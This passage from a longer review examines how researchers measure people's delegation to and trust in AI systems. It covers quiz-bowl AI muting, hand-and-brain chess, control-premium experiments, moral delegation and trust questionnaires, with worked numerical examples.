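The low error rates on bonus questions also depend on which opportunities are counted. The 3.9 per cent comes to about 39 missed answers out of 998. About 20 of those came from the 31 cases in which one AI teammate had backed the team's wrong answer, an error rate of 64.5 per cent. About 8 of the 11 abandoned right answers came from the 62 cases in which neither AI had backed the team. Most of the other opportunities were easy, which lowered the average error rates. The denominators are also inconsistent with the study's total of 1,440 decisions,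 because 998 and 666 add up to 1,664 and no decision could belong to both groups.

### Scoring the mutes against perfect foresight

Gor and colleagues asked whether muting the AI helped and whether teams did it at the right time. For each opportunity to mute, they estimated how many tossup points the team would have scored with the AI active and with it muted. They then found the policy that would have earned the most points if the team had known every question and every AI answer in advance.

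A made-up game of six tossups shows the calculation. For each question, the second column gives the AI's effect on the team's score if it is active, and the third gives its total effect if the team mutes it after that question.

| Tossup | Effect of the AI if active | Total if muted after this tossup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | −5 | 5 |
| 4 | +10 | 15 |
| 5 | −5 | 10 |
| 6 | −5 | 5 |

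A team that never mutes the AI gains 5 points from it. With perfect foresight, it would mute the AI after the fourth question and gain 15. A team that mutes after the fifth gains 10, so it gets 5 of the 10 extra points that muting could have brought:

share of possible gain = (team's points − points with the AI always active) / (points with foresight − points with the AI always active) = (10 − 5) / (15 − 5) = 50 per cent

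In the tournament, eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them active throughout, and captured 79 per cent of the possible gain. The exception was a strong team that muted too aggressively and lost points its AI teammates would have won.

The timing looks much worse, with only 9 per cent of mutes coming at the best moment, 73 per cent too late and 18 per cent too early. Early mutes were further from the best moment than late ones, missing it by an average of 9.8 questions, or about half a game.

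Gor and colleagues also write that the average mute came 3.4 questions too early, which does not fit the other figures. If 18 per cent of mutes were 9.8 questions early and all the rest were on time, the average would be only 1.8 questions early, and the late mutes must reduce that further. They may have meant 3.4 questions too late, in which case the late mutes came about seven questions late on average.

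Some of the inputs are guesses too, because when an AI buzzed early and got the answer wrong, nobody can know whether a human teammate would have gone on to get it right. The score also leaves out bonus questions, although a team that lost a tossup could miss out on up to 30 bonus points. The 79 per cent is therefore an estimate of how well teams managed their tossup points, and the effect of muting on the final result may have been larger or smaller.

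### Why hindsight is too strict and a default too lenient

Perfect foresight gives an upper bound that, according to Gor and colleagues, real teams cannot reach, but it is a poor way to judge a single mute. In the made-up game, the best moment to mute the AI comes right after it has answered correctly, when it has won 20 points and lost 5, and no sensible team would mute it then.

This applies beyond the example, because a wrong buzz lowers the total, so muting the AI just before it would always have been better than muting it just after. A team that mutes in response to an error therefore always mutes later than the best moment, even though errors are its main evidence that something is wrong. Some of the 73 per cent must be late for this reason alone.

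A fairer test would judge the team's timing by what the team could have known. If an AI's buzz has a probability p of being right, it is worth 10p − 5(1 − p), or 15p − 5, points on average. A team that would expect 4 points from the same question without the AI should mute it once p falls below 0.6. Suppose the team starts with an estimate of 0.7, held as firmly as if it had seen ten buzzes. The estimate would fall to 0.64 after one wrong answer and 0.58 after two, so the team should wait for the second error before muting the AI. Judged against the perfect-foresight policy, this team would be late if the AI had nothing more to contribute, because that policy would have muted the AI before either error.

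Conversely, an active AI may not reflect any decision, because the AI agents started each game unmuted. The extra step needed to mute them seems more likely to have lowered muting rates than raised them, because people tend to skip optional steps when they are busy. Gor and colleagues suggest instead that this step might have inflated the rates.

Experimenters can remove the default by making people choose each time, as Biswas and colleagues did, but people may still repeat their last choice out of habit. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had 116 people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants chose between automatic inspection and checking the image themselves. Bad weather reduced the accuracy of automatic inspection from 90 to 50 per cent, well below the 75 per cent or more that the experimenters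 expected of people. An on-screen indicator showed the drop, but participants who received no further warning did not change their choices.

Other participants got a cue, such as a warning sign or a sound, when they chose automatic inspection in bad weather after doing so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. These cues shifted people towards manual inspection. The indicator had already shown that the system was less reliable, so the cues probably worked by interrupting a habit. Okamura and Yamada treat choosing the automatic mode as a sign that people trust it more than themselves, but some participants may just have stopped reconsidering the choice.

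### Switching roles with a chess partner

In some tasks, the person always delegates part of the work and chooses only which part. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, studied this with "hand-and-brain" chess, in which one partner, the brain, names a type of piece and the other, the hand, chooses a move with a piece of that type. Twenty-one members of a chess club, from beginners to strong club players, each played a full game with an AI partner against a computer opponent. The partner was Maia, a chess engine that imitates human play, set to the level of an intermediate club player. Participants did not know how strong it was.

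Before every move, the participant chose a role and the AI took the other. The software logged each choice, and a switch was any choice that differed from the one on the previous turn. Over 1,167 moves, participants chose the hand role 609 times and the brain role 558 times, and switched 405 times. The switch rate was 35 per cent, excluding the 21 opening moves, which could not be switches.

Before the game, most participants said they would rather be the brain with a partner of similar or lower rating (13 of 21) and the hand with a stronger one (14 of 21). Their choices during play also depended on the position and on what they had just seen the AI do. After an early AI move lost a knight, one player began choosing the brain to limit the AI's options. Another chose the hand in an obvious position "to see if it knows to move" a piece that was under attack. That player handed over the decision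 to test the AI, which would look the same in a log as handing it over out of trust. Under time pressure, one participant favoured the hand to avoid having to think about what the AI might do, and another favoured the brain because the AI moved fast.

In these interviews, many participants felt that the brain role gave them more control because they chose the piece. A researcher reading the log could easily count that role as the greater delegation, because the AI makes the actual move. Each role hands over one decision and keeps another, so the switch rate measures how often people changed who made which decision, not whether they delegated more to the AI.

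Nargund and colleagues then tried to predict the switches. They removed opening moves and positions that were already won or lost, which left 992 choices. Participants' gaze was more scattered over the screen before a switch than before a decision to stay. A measure of how critical the position was did not differ significantly between the two. Moves after a switch were worse, with an expected loss about 29 per cent higher according to a strong chess engine. Switching may not have caused the errors, because players may have switched when they were confused, and after a switch to the brain the AI chose the move.

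The researchers trained a classifier on the board position, gaze, timing and recent choices, and tested it on players who were not in the training data. Its precision (the share of predicted switches that were real), averaged over different thresholds, was 0.56, compared with 0.39 for random guessing. At the threshold they chose, it detected 56 per cent of the switches, and about half of the switches it predicted were not real.

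The state of the game predicted the player's coming choice better than gaze did. A version of the classifier with only the board position scored 0.51, and one with only gaze and timing scored 0.42, barely above chance. Adding gaze, timing and the history of play to the board position improved the score modestly. These results suggest that gaze did not contribute strongly, contrary to the paper's discussion.

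After the game, participants rated their trust in the AI at 3.0 on average, the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 6. Winners averaged 3.36 and those who lost or drew averaged 2.44, a difference that could be due to chance in a group this small (p = .117). Each player gave only one trust score for about 56 role choices, so the score cannot show whether trust fell before a particular switch. Players also gave the score after learning the result, so it may partly reflect how the game ended.

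### Delegating often and delegating well

A delegation rate, like a control share, does not show whether the person delegated the right cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) scores how often people rely on the AI separately from how well they choose the cases. The framework compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how often the AI and the person are right in cases of that kind, but not which of them is right this time. It also calculates the best score this decision-maker could get if forced to choose the AI exactly as often as the people did.

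reliance loss = (ideal score − ideal score at the person's rate) / possible gain

discrimination loss = (ideal score at the person's rate − person's score) / possible gain

The possible gain is the difference between the ideal score and the score from the better of two fixed policies, always using the AI or never using it. Reliance loss is the score lost by choosing the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the score lost by choosing it in the wrong cases.

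Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did accept its answers more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from choosing the wrong questions on which to accept the AI's answers.

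When almost every case in the data is unique, the ideal decision-maker in the main calculation in effect learns the result of each one, so it again has perfect foresight. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions.

They designed the method for adoption, but it also works for delegation if the ideal decision-maker doesn't see the AI's answer. For example, a drone inspection like Okamura and Yamada's might have ten checkpoints in clear weather and ten in fog. The automatic inspection is right 90 per cent of the time in clear weather and 50 per cent in fog, and each inspector is right 75 per cent of the time in both. Anna delegates the ten clear checkpoints, Ben delegates the ten foggy ones, and Carla delegates all twenty.

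| Inspector | Delegation rate | Expected correct reports | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 | 9 + 7.5 = 16.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 7.5 + 5 = 12.5 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Carla | 1.0 | 9 + 5 = 14 | 1.7 | 0 |

Anna's score is the ideal one. Inspecting everything by hand would give 15 correct reports, so delegating at the right times can add 1.5. Ben delegates exactly as often as Anna but gets four fewer reports right, and he would have done better inspecting everything by hand. Carla, who never takes control, gets 1.5 more reports right than Ben.

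## Offering a paid choice between deciding and delegating

In the drone example, an inspector who refuses to delegate gets fewer reports right, but the score does not measure how much that inspector would give up to stay in control. Behavioural economists measure this by letting participants choose whether to make a decision themselves or leave it to an AI, then paying them a prize if the decision is right. A participant who keeps a decision that the AI would probably make better gives up expected pay, and researchers can calculate how much.

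### From one choice to a list of offers

Suppose a correct decision earns £10 and a participant is right 60 per cent of the time. The experimenter offers an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, and the participant turns it down. Deciding is worth £6 on average and delegating £7, so the participant has given up an average of £1 to keep control. A single yes-or-no choice like this gives only a lower bound on how much the participant would give up, since they may have been close to accepting or might refuse even a perfect AI.

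Researchers can narrow this down with a list of AIs that get steadily better:

| AI's success rate | Average pay from delegating | Average pay from deciding | Participant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | £6.00 | £6.00 | Decide |
| 65% | £6.50 | £6.00 | Decide |
| 70% | £7.00 | £6.00 | Decide |
| 75% | £7.50 | £6.00 | Delegate |
| 80% | £8.00 | £6.00 | Delegate |

This participant switches somewhere between 70 and 75 per cent, and a list with smaller steps would narrow that range. After the participant completes the list, the experimenter draws one row at random and carries out the choice made in it.

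The random draw gives participants a reason to answer honestly. Their answers don't affect which row is drawn, so they can't get a better offer by holding out, as they might in ordinary bargaining. A participant who prefers delegating to the 75 per cent AI but writes "decide" in that row gains nothing in the other rows, and gets the option they like less if that row is drawn.

The list can vary the money instead of the success rate. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) varied what participants earned for ceding control to an algorithm and told only some of them how well it performed. That information made people more willing to rely on the algorithm when ceding control cost them more than trusting their own assessment, but they still used it less than they should have.

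A third method is to offer delegation case by case, with a different AI or price each time, and estimate the offer at which the person delegates half the time. This keeps participants from seeing the whole list and picking a tidy switching point, but they have to make many more choices. The offers also need to fall near the point where people change their minds, because researchers learn little about what people would refuse from an offer almost everyone accepts. When Biswas and colleagues recorded case-by-case choices, belief in the AI's accuracy influenced delegation most strongly on grammar trials, where people delegated least, and most weakly on picture questions, a pattern they suspect reflects a ceiling effect.

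### What the control premium contains

The control premium is the expected reward a person gives up in order to keep a decision. Let V be the prize, h the person's own chance of success, and a the AI's chance of success at the point where the person doesn't mind who decides. Deciding is worth hV on average and delegating is worth aV, so:

control premium = aV − hV = (a − h)V

If the participant in the table switches at exactly 72 per cent, the premium is (0.72 − 0.60) × £10, or £1.20.

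That calculation uses the participant's real success rate, which they may not know. If they believe they are right 70 per cent of the time, they think they are giving up only (0.72 − 0.70) × £10, or £0.20. The other £1.00 comes from overconfidence. A researcher who did not ask about beliefs would report a preference for control six times as large as the real one.

A participant's attitude to risk does not affect this calculation, because both options pay either £10 or nothing. The option with the better chance of winning is better for cautious and adventurous people alike. This changes if the AI charges a fee, because the prizes then differ.

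Researchers also have to give participants a reason to state their beliefs honestly. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) did this by comparing each participant's stated chance of answering a question correctly with a random probability. If the stated chance was higher, the participant won $20 for a correct answer. If not, they got a lottery ticket that paid $20 with the random probability. Someone who believes their chance is 60 per cent but states 70 will sometimes bet on themselves when they could have had a lottery ticket with a 65 per cent chance of winning.

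The penalty for small exaggerations is slight. If all random numbers are equally likely, overstating a belief by 10 percentage points costs an average of 10 cents when the prize is $20.

Owens and colleagues also point out a deeper problem, which is that people who like control may overstate their chance of success because the method asks them to choose between relying on themselves and relying on chance. The participant in the example could believe their chance is 60 per cent and still state 70 because they enjoy betting on themselves. The correction for overconfidence would then remove £1.00 of real taste for control. Owens and colleagues therefore think their estimate of the premium is more likely to be too low than too high.

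### Betting on a quiz partner

The experiment had 108 participants, mostly students, and no AI. Each person was matched with a partner who took a different quiz. In the three main conditions, participants previewed the questions from both quizzes and estimated how likely each question was to be answered correctly. They then made ten choices, each between two bets. One paid $20 if they answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if their partner answered a different question correctly. When they chose, they saw their earlier estimates but not the questions.

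People with accurate beliefs who wanted only money would have bet on themselves half the time. Participants did so in 59.9 per cent of choices. They would have done so in 56.3 per cent if they had always followed their own estimates, so overconfidence explains about two-thirds of the excess and a preference for control explains the rest. Participants seemed willing to give up expected winnings for control mainly when the loss was small. When their estimates for the two bets were within 10 percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8 per cent of the time, compared with 53.8 per cent if they had followed their estimates.

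The average premium was between $0.62 and $1.19, or 8 to 15 per cent of a bet's average earnings, depending on how Owens and colleagues placed each person's switching point. But few participants had a premium near the average. By the more cautious method, 45 of the 69 people whose choices fitted a switching point had no premium, 18 had a positive premium, averaging $3.02, and six would pay to give up control. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) also found that the preference for making one's own choices varied widely in a large online sample.

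The 2014 published version of Owens and colleagues' study gives a larger effect: participants bet on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time, against a predicted 56.4 per cent. The working paper reports the same 64.9 per cent for a separate group of 22 people, who saw the questions while choosing and never estimated any probabilities. If the published comparison relies on that group, it compares some people's choices with other people's beliefs. According to the working paper, the rate is higher in this group because seeing the probabilities discourages people from making a choice that plainly loses money.

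In this experiment, participants and their human partners took their own quizzes regardless of the bets, so participants chose only whose performance would determine their pay. This design isolates a preference for depending on oneself, but it leaves out much of what delegating to an AI partner involves, such as letting it act in one's place.

### Paying to choose between meaningless shapes

In *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), an algorithm acted in the participant's place. Fifty people chose between pairs of coloured shapes. In one block of trials, the correct shape won £10 and the wrong one won nothing. In the other, the wrong shape lost £10 and the correct one lost nothing. Participants were told to look for rules "if any", but the outcomes were random, so everyone had a 50 per cent chance of picking the correct shape.

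After practising alone, participants could hand each choice to an "artificial advisor". Each trial had a new one, with its success rate and fee on the screen. The fee was due only if the algorithm picked the right shape, so on a gain trial:

value of delegating = success rate × (£10 − fee)

An algorithm that is right 90 per cent of the time and charges £5 is therefore worth £4.50, whereas a participant's own choice was worth £5. The paper's example gives £4 for the algorithm because it subtracts the whole fee. The experimenters set the offers so that delegating was the better option on half the trials.

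Participants delegated on about 29 per cent of trials. They kept the choice on 47 per cent of the gain trials where they should have delegated, but delegated on 5 per cent of those where they should have kept it. On average, they were indifferent between deciding and delegating when the algorithm was worth £8.15, a premium of £3.15 over the £5 their own choice was worth. They believed they were right 56.7 per cent of the time, and correcting for this belief reduced the premium to £2.50.

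For losses, the premium was £4.18 before the correction and £3.53 after it, which was not statistically significantly different from the premium for gains. These premiums apply at the point of indifference. The average loss per trial was much smaller, about £0.70, because many offers were clearly good or clearly bad.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that people value choice for its own sake. But they corrected only for participants' beliefs about their own accuracy, and assumed that participants accepted the algorithms' stated success rates. Participants had spent 120 trials failing to find a rule, so they had some reason to doubt that any algorithm could pick the right shape 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Suppose someone is indifferent between choosing for themselves and delegating to a free algorithm with a stated success rate of 81.5 per cent, but believes the real rate is 65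 per cent. If they have the average belief in their own accuracy, their premium for choosing would be about £0.83 instead of £2.50, with the rest of the £2.50 due to distrust of the algorithm.

Another result counts against this explanation. Participants were asked how well they had delegated, and their average estimate was close to the true figure of about three-quarters of choices correct. People who thought the success rates were false should have believed that their refusals were correct. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues infer that participants knew they were paying for control. Participants may also have given a modest estimate because they were unsure, and it happened to be accurate. Asking them to estimate the algorithms' success rates, as Owens and colleagues did for partners, would have been a more direct test.

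### Why the experiment needs a human delegate

People who rarely delegate to an AI may distrust it, or they may dislike handing the decision to anyone. Studies of "algorithm aversion", the reluctance to use algorithms even when they outperform people, often can't distinguish these reasons because participants can delegate only to the AI.

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) offered the same participants both an AI and a human delegate in two paid laboratory experiments, one about hiring and the other about forecasting. The experiments also differed in the type and number of decisions. Participants used both delegates too little, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that algorithm aversion may have less to do with distrust of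 AI than with a general preference for making one's own decisions.

Suppose the participant who switches to the AI at 72 per cent would switch to a human only at 76 per cent. Their control premium is then £1.20 against the AI and £1.60 against the human. A researcher who measured only the AI premium might report that this participant is averse to AI, although the participant would rather delegate to an AI than to a human.

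The £0.40 difference is useful because any general reluctance to give up decisions affects both premiums and cancels out. It does not show that the person trusts the AI, since they might distrust both delegates but distrust the human more. People may also have reasons to avoid a human that don't apply to software, such as embarrassment about needing help. Adding a lottery with the same chance of success would give a baseline that involves nobody's judgement.

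A fair comparison between human and machine delegates requires that participants not think one is more competent. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) describes one way to ensure this. Participants first solved logic puzzles, and the experimenters then offered each a human or a machine delegate. Those offered a human saw a chart of how the other people in the room had performed, and the experimenters programmed the machine to match that performance. Without this match, some participants might compare a capable AI with an average stranger, and others a crude program with an expert.

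Some researchers use the term "control premium" without measuring one. In a negotiation experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people preferred an AI that advised them to one that negotiated for them, although the negotiating AI earned them more. The paper attributes this preference to a control premium only after the fact. One participant who preferred the adviser said "I still have full control", which fits that explanation, but another who rejected the AI said "I don't trust AI bots". The preference may also partly be for adoption over delegation.

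### Handing over a moral decision

Surveys and hypothetical dilemmas suggest that people don't want AI to make moral decisions. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) tested whether this holds for people who have to make a moral decision themselves. Participants chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net that would protect one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The net was the default. The choice did not affect participants' own pay, but the experimenters carried it out for one participant in ten.

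Before choosing, half of the participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and the other half could delegate it to another participant, whose own choice would then apply. They received no details about how the AI or the other participant decided, and those who delegated would not learn the result. In the first study, with 800 participants, 17 per cent delegated to the AI and 6.75 per cent to the human. In the second, with more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, the rates were 27.8 per cent for the AI and 18.3 per cent for the human.

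Most people kept the decision whichever delegate they could use, but they were more likely to give it up when the delegate was an AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found the same pattern, although here each person saw only one delegate and could not compare the two. Unlike hiring or forecasting, the donation has no agreed right answer, so researchers have no success rate to put in the formula. They can compare delegation rates but cannot calculate a control premium or say that people delegated too little.

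The second study also tested whether real consequences matter. Some participants made the choice knowing that no donation would follow:

| Consequences | Delegated to the AI | Delegated to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Hypothetical | 25.9% | 20.7% |

The AI's advantage was about 14 percentage points when the donation was real and 5 when it was hypothetical. A researcher who used only the hypothetical version would have found the right direction but missed most of the advantage.

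### Whether people delegate to avoid responsibility

In the donation experiments, people may have delegated because they did not want to be responsible for leaving some children without help. If so, a high delegation rate would reflect a wish to escape the decision more than confidence in the AI. This motive works against the taste for control. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* models delegation this way, so that people may dislike losing control but may value no longer being responsible for the outcome. A person with a premium of zero might feel neither motive, or both equally strongly.

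Some of the donation results fit the explanation. In the first study, 9.8 per cent of people who found the decision very easy delegated it, compared with 23.7 per cent of those who found it very difficult. In the second, people who delegated rated their responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale, and the difference was larger when they delegated to an AI. Neither result establishes causation. In the second study, for example, people who felt less responsible to begin with may have been more willing to delegate.

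Judging by the reasons participants gave, however, the wish to hand over responsibility accounts for almost none of the gap in delegation between the AI and the human. In the first study, 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and 19 per cent wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to the human, 4 per cent expected a better decision and 44 per cent wanted to hand over responsibility. Because far more people delegated to the AI, the number who wanted to hand over responsibility was similar for both, at about 13 for the AI and 12 for the human. About 30 people expected a better decision from the AI, while only one expected it from the human.

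Hüholt and Szech suggest that people who want to escape responsibility may persuade themselves that the AI will make a better decision, so that they can delegate with a clear conscience. As evidence, they report that people offered an AI delegate rated AI's moral capability higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale). People offered a human delegate rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned the conditions at random, so the conditions probably caused the difference.

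However, the difference is small, and participants gave the ratings after deciding whether to delegate. Some may have thought harder about what the AI could do because a real donation depended on it, and come to a more favourable view without needing an excuse. The belief was not well founded in any case, because the AI was a neural network trained to imitate the choices of participants who had decided for themselves.

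A wish to avoid responsibility also does not easily explain the effect of real consequences. If people delegate to avoid responsibility, a real donation should make them more likely to use either delegate, but delegation to the human fell. Bad outcomes should also increase delegation, because there is more to regret, but in the first donation study, participants who had to choose which of two donations to destroy did not delegate significantly more than the others. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also found no difference between gains and losses, though in their experiment participants bore the losses themselves.

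Experiments can also test whether people delegate more when delegating gives them an excuse to cheat. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that people more often asked machines to cheat when they did not have to spell out how. Participants privately rolled a die ten times and earned 1 to 6 cents per roll, depending on the number reported, so they could earn more by having the machine report higher numbers than they had rolled.

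In one study, Köbis and colleagues divided 801 people into a group that reported the rolls themselves and three groups that could either report them or delegate the reporting to a machine. To delegate, one group had to give the machine an exact rule for each number, another chose data to train it on, and the third set a dial between accuracy and profit. About half delegated with each method. The researchers had expected more people to delegate with the training data or the dial, because both let them obtain a dishonest report without asking for it outright.

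The method of delegating affected how honest people's requests were. Among those who delegated, about 75 per cent were honest with the exact rule, 50 per cent with the training data and 15 per cent with the dial. Of those who had to report the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. Köbis and colleagues found very similar rates in an earlier study in which people had to delegate. If dishonest people had delegated in order to cheat, those who chose to delegate should have been less honest than those who had to.

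These results suggest that an easier excuse for cheating does not lead many people to delegate, even though it changes how they behave once they do. The results are weaker evidence about whether people delegate to avoid responsibility in general, because at most 60 cents was at stake and a delegation rate of about half could mean that people did not care who reported the rolls. Someone who does not need an excuse to cheat for a few cents might still want to avoid deciding which children get help.

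Participants' willingness to delegate may also depend on whether others can tell that they delegated. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants gave a language model 41 per cent of their decisions on average when the other player could not tell whether they had delegated. An experimenter would have to compare that rate with the rate when the other player can tell, to separate fear of other people's blame from a private dislike of responsibility.

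### Why sending money to an AI measures something else

Economists also measure trust with a game in which one player sends money to another, who may send some back. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries play it with a chatbot after a short conversation. Participants started with 100 points worth real money. The experimenters tripled whatever a participant sent, and the chatbot then decided how much of it to return.

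If a participant sends x points and the chatbot returns a share r of the tripled amount, the participant ends with:

points = 100 − x + 3rx = 100 + (3r − 1)x

A participant interested only in average earnings would therefore send all 100 points if they expected the chatbot to return more than a third of the tripled amount, and none if they expected less. Someone who sends 50 is probably hedging. Two people who both expect half of the tripled amount back might send 100 and 30 because one is more comfortable with risk.

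The amount sent depends on what return people expect and how much risk they will take, neither of which is willingness to delegate. The participant has no task to hand over, because only the chatbot can decide how much to return. Sending nothing also differs from refusing to delegate, because it guarantees the participant 100 points, whereas someone who refuses to delegate a decision still has to make it and may get it wrong.

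The instructions also complicate the measure because they described the chatbot as motivated to maximise its own points. In a one-round game, a chatbot that did this would return nothing, so anyone who took the instructions literally should have sent nothing.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used the game to test whether people trust a chatbot more when it is more humanlike. They gave some versions a name, a human emoji, a varied typing speed and a warmer manner. People found the most humanlike version more human than the least humanlike one, but sent both practically the same amount (p = .97). This is good evidence that the design did not change how much people would risk on the chatbot's generosity, but the game did not test whether it made them more willing to let the chatbot make a decision for them.

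The game can include real delegation if players can hand over the choice of how much to send. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) did this with lenders and borrowers. Lenders could make the lending decision or delegate it, and were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human. Borrowers were less likely to repay after a lender delegated, especially to an algorithm, because they felt the lender had made less effort. A lender who expects this has a financial reason to keep the decision, even with complete confidence in the algorithm and no desire for control.

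## Asking people about their trust and their willingness to delegate

A lender might keep a decision because the borrower could resent an algorithm, or because the lender thinks the algorithm is bad at lending. The choice is the same either way, and the simplest way to learn the reason is to ask. Asking is also quicker than building a task with prizes. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. But the questions differ considerably, and some that are used to measure trust measure something else.

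### Scoring the twelve-item checklist

The most widely used published questionnaire is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which later papers also call the Trust in Automation Scale, among other names. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes its development. Participants rate 12 statements about a system from 1, "not at all", to 7, "extremely". The first five express distrust, for example that the system misleads people or that its actions will cause harm. The other seven are positive, for example that the user can depend on the system.

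To get a single score, researchers reverse each distrust rating by subtracting it from 8, then average all 12 numbers:

overall score = (sum of reversed distrust ratings + sum of trust ratings) / 12

Suppose someone who has just worked with a robot rates the distrust items 3, 2, 4, 5 and 2, and the trust items 5, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 2. The reversed distrust ratings are 5, 6, 4, 3 and 6, which add up to 24. The trust ratings add up to 30, so the overall score is 54/12, or 4.5.

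Other researchers keep two scores and reverse nothing. This person's distrust score is then 16/5, or 3.2, and their trust score is 30/7, or 4.3. The choice matters because very different answers can produce the same overall score:

| Respondent | Distrust score | Trust score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person above | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| A newcomer who has seen nothing bad, but little to rely on | 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
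| Someone who ticks 7 for every item without reading | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |

### Four questions that researchers often pool

The checklist measures trust in one system, while trait trust questionnaires measure a person's general readiness to trust machines, usually before they use the system. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) used a six-item trait trust questionnaire that includes "My tendency to trust machines is high". Their questionnaire about trusting people has the same item with "others" in place of "machines". Participants rate each item from 1 to 7, and the score is the average. According to Kohn and colleagues, this general readiness matters less as people gain experience with a particular system.

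The Multidimensional Measure of Trust, from which Conlon and colleagues took their reliability and capability scales, measures trust in one particular robot. Its 16 items cover performance and moral qualities such as sincerity. Participants can skip any item that doesn't seem to apply, such as the sincerity of a vacuum cleaner, but this complicates scoring. If a performance scale has four items and one person rates three of them 6 and skips the last, their average is 6. Another person who gives the same three ratings and rates the last item 2 averages 5, although the first person may have skipped that item because they had no evidence about it.

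Many researchers write their own questions, often just one asking how much the participant trusts the system. Kohn and colleagues found that custom measures were more common than any published questionnaire. A single question is easy to repeat, but it leaves each participant to decide what "trust" means, and researchers have no related items to check the answer against.

Other researchers ask people to estimate how often the system is right, from 0 to 100, and treat the answer as trust. Kohn and colleagues caution against relying on such ratings alone, but the great advantage of these estimates is that researchers can check them against the system's actual accuracy. If an AI is right 60 per cent of the time, an estimate of 80 is 20 points too high, but a trust rating of 5 can't be checked this way.

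Stated willingness to delegate is a further question, and a person's answers to all four can point in different directions. Suppose Priya and Tom both have an AI agent that can write birthday messages to their friends:

| Question | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| General readiness to trust machines (1 to 7) | 2 | 6 |
| Trust in this agent (1 to 7) | 6 | 3 |
| Estimated share of messages that would be suitable (0 to 100) | 95 | 60 |
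| How much of the task the agent should do (0 to 4) | 1 | 3 |

People's trust in an agent can be a poor guide to what they would delegate to it. Priya is wary of machines in general, but she trusts this agent because it has served her well for months. She still wants to write her messages herself because she enjoys it. Tom likes gadgets but has little trust in this agent because it has disappointed him. He would let it write his messages anyway, since he finds the task tedious and his friends forgive a clumsy message.

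Published scales can mix these questions too. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists the 19 items of Körber's questionnaire. They include statements that the system works reliably, that its developers are trustworthy, that the respondent already knows similar systems, and that people should be careful with unfamiliar ones. The questionnaire has separate subscales, but researchers can also combine all 19 answers into one trust score.

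McGrath and colleagues' results show why general readiness to trust machines needs its own score. In their first study, 270 people each read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that had performed well or badly. General readiness correlated with checklist scores at between .41 and .67 among those who read about good performance, but at between −.09 and .15 among those who read about bad performance. Reading about failure seems to have outweighed this general readiness. Readiness to trust other people did not predict trust in any of the three systems.

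### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as two ends of one scale because they found that words close in meaning to trust were far from distrust. They had 120 people rate how closely 96 words, such as "loyalty" and "betray", relate to trust or to distrust. Each person rated the words for only one of the two. They then averaged the ratings for each word and found a correlation of about −.95 between the trust averages and the distrust averages.

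This shows that the words have opposite meanings. Nobody in the study rated an actual system, so the result doesn't show that trusting a system rules out distrusting it. Someone may trust a chatbot to write a poem but distrust the references it supplies.

The statements had little testing. Jian and colleagues asked 30 people, ten for each of three kinds of trust, to judge how similar 30 words were, comparing them in pairs, and turned the resulting groups of words into 12 statements. The HRI Scale Database's expert reviewers say it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements before publication. They also noted that the groups behind the statements seem to match those for trust between people, not trust in machines. This may be a labelling error, because one of those groups is labelled as trust in machines in the 1998 report's text but as trust between people in its diagrams.

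Scharowski and colleagues ran the missing test. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two short videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI performed well in one video and failed in the other. When the chatbot failed, it said, for example, that the sky is brown. After each video, participants filled in the checklist with "AI" in place of "system".

A model with one dimension fitted the answers poorly. It scored .887 on a common index of fit, for which researchers usually want at least .95. A model with separate dimensions for trust and distrust scored .952, but it missed the usual standard on another index, scoring .103 when the value should be below .06. Trust and distrust correlated at −.70. Positive emotions correlated more strongly with trust (.41) than with distrust (−.17).

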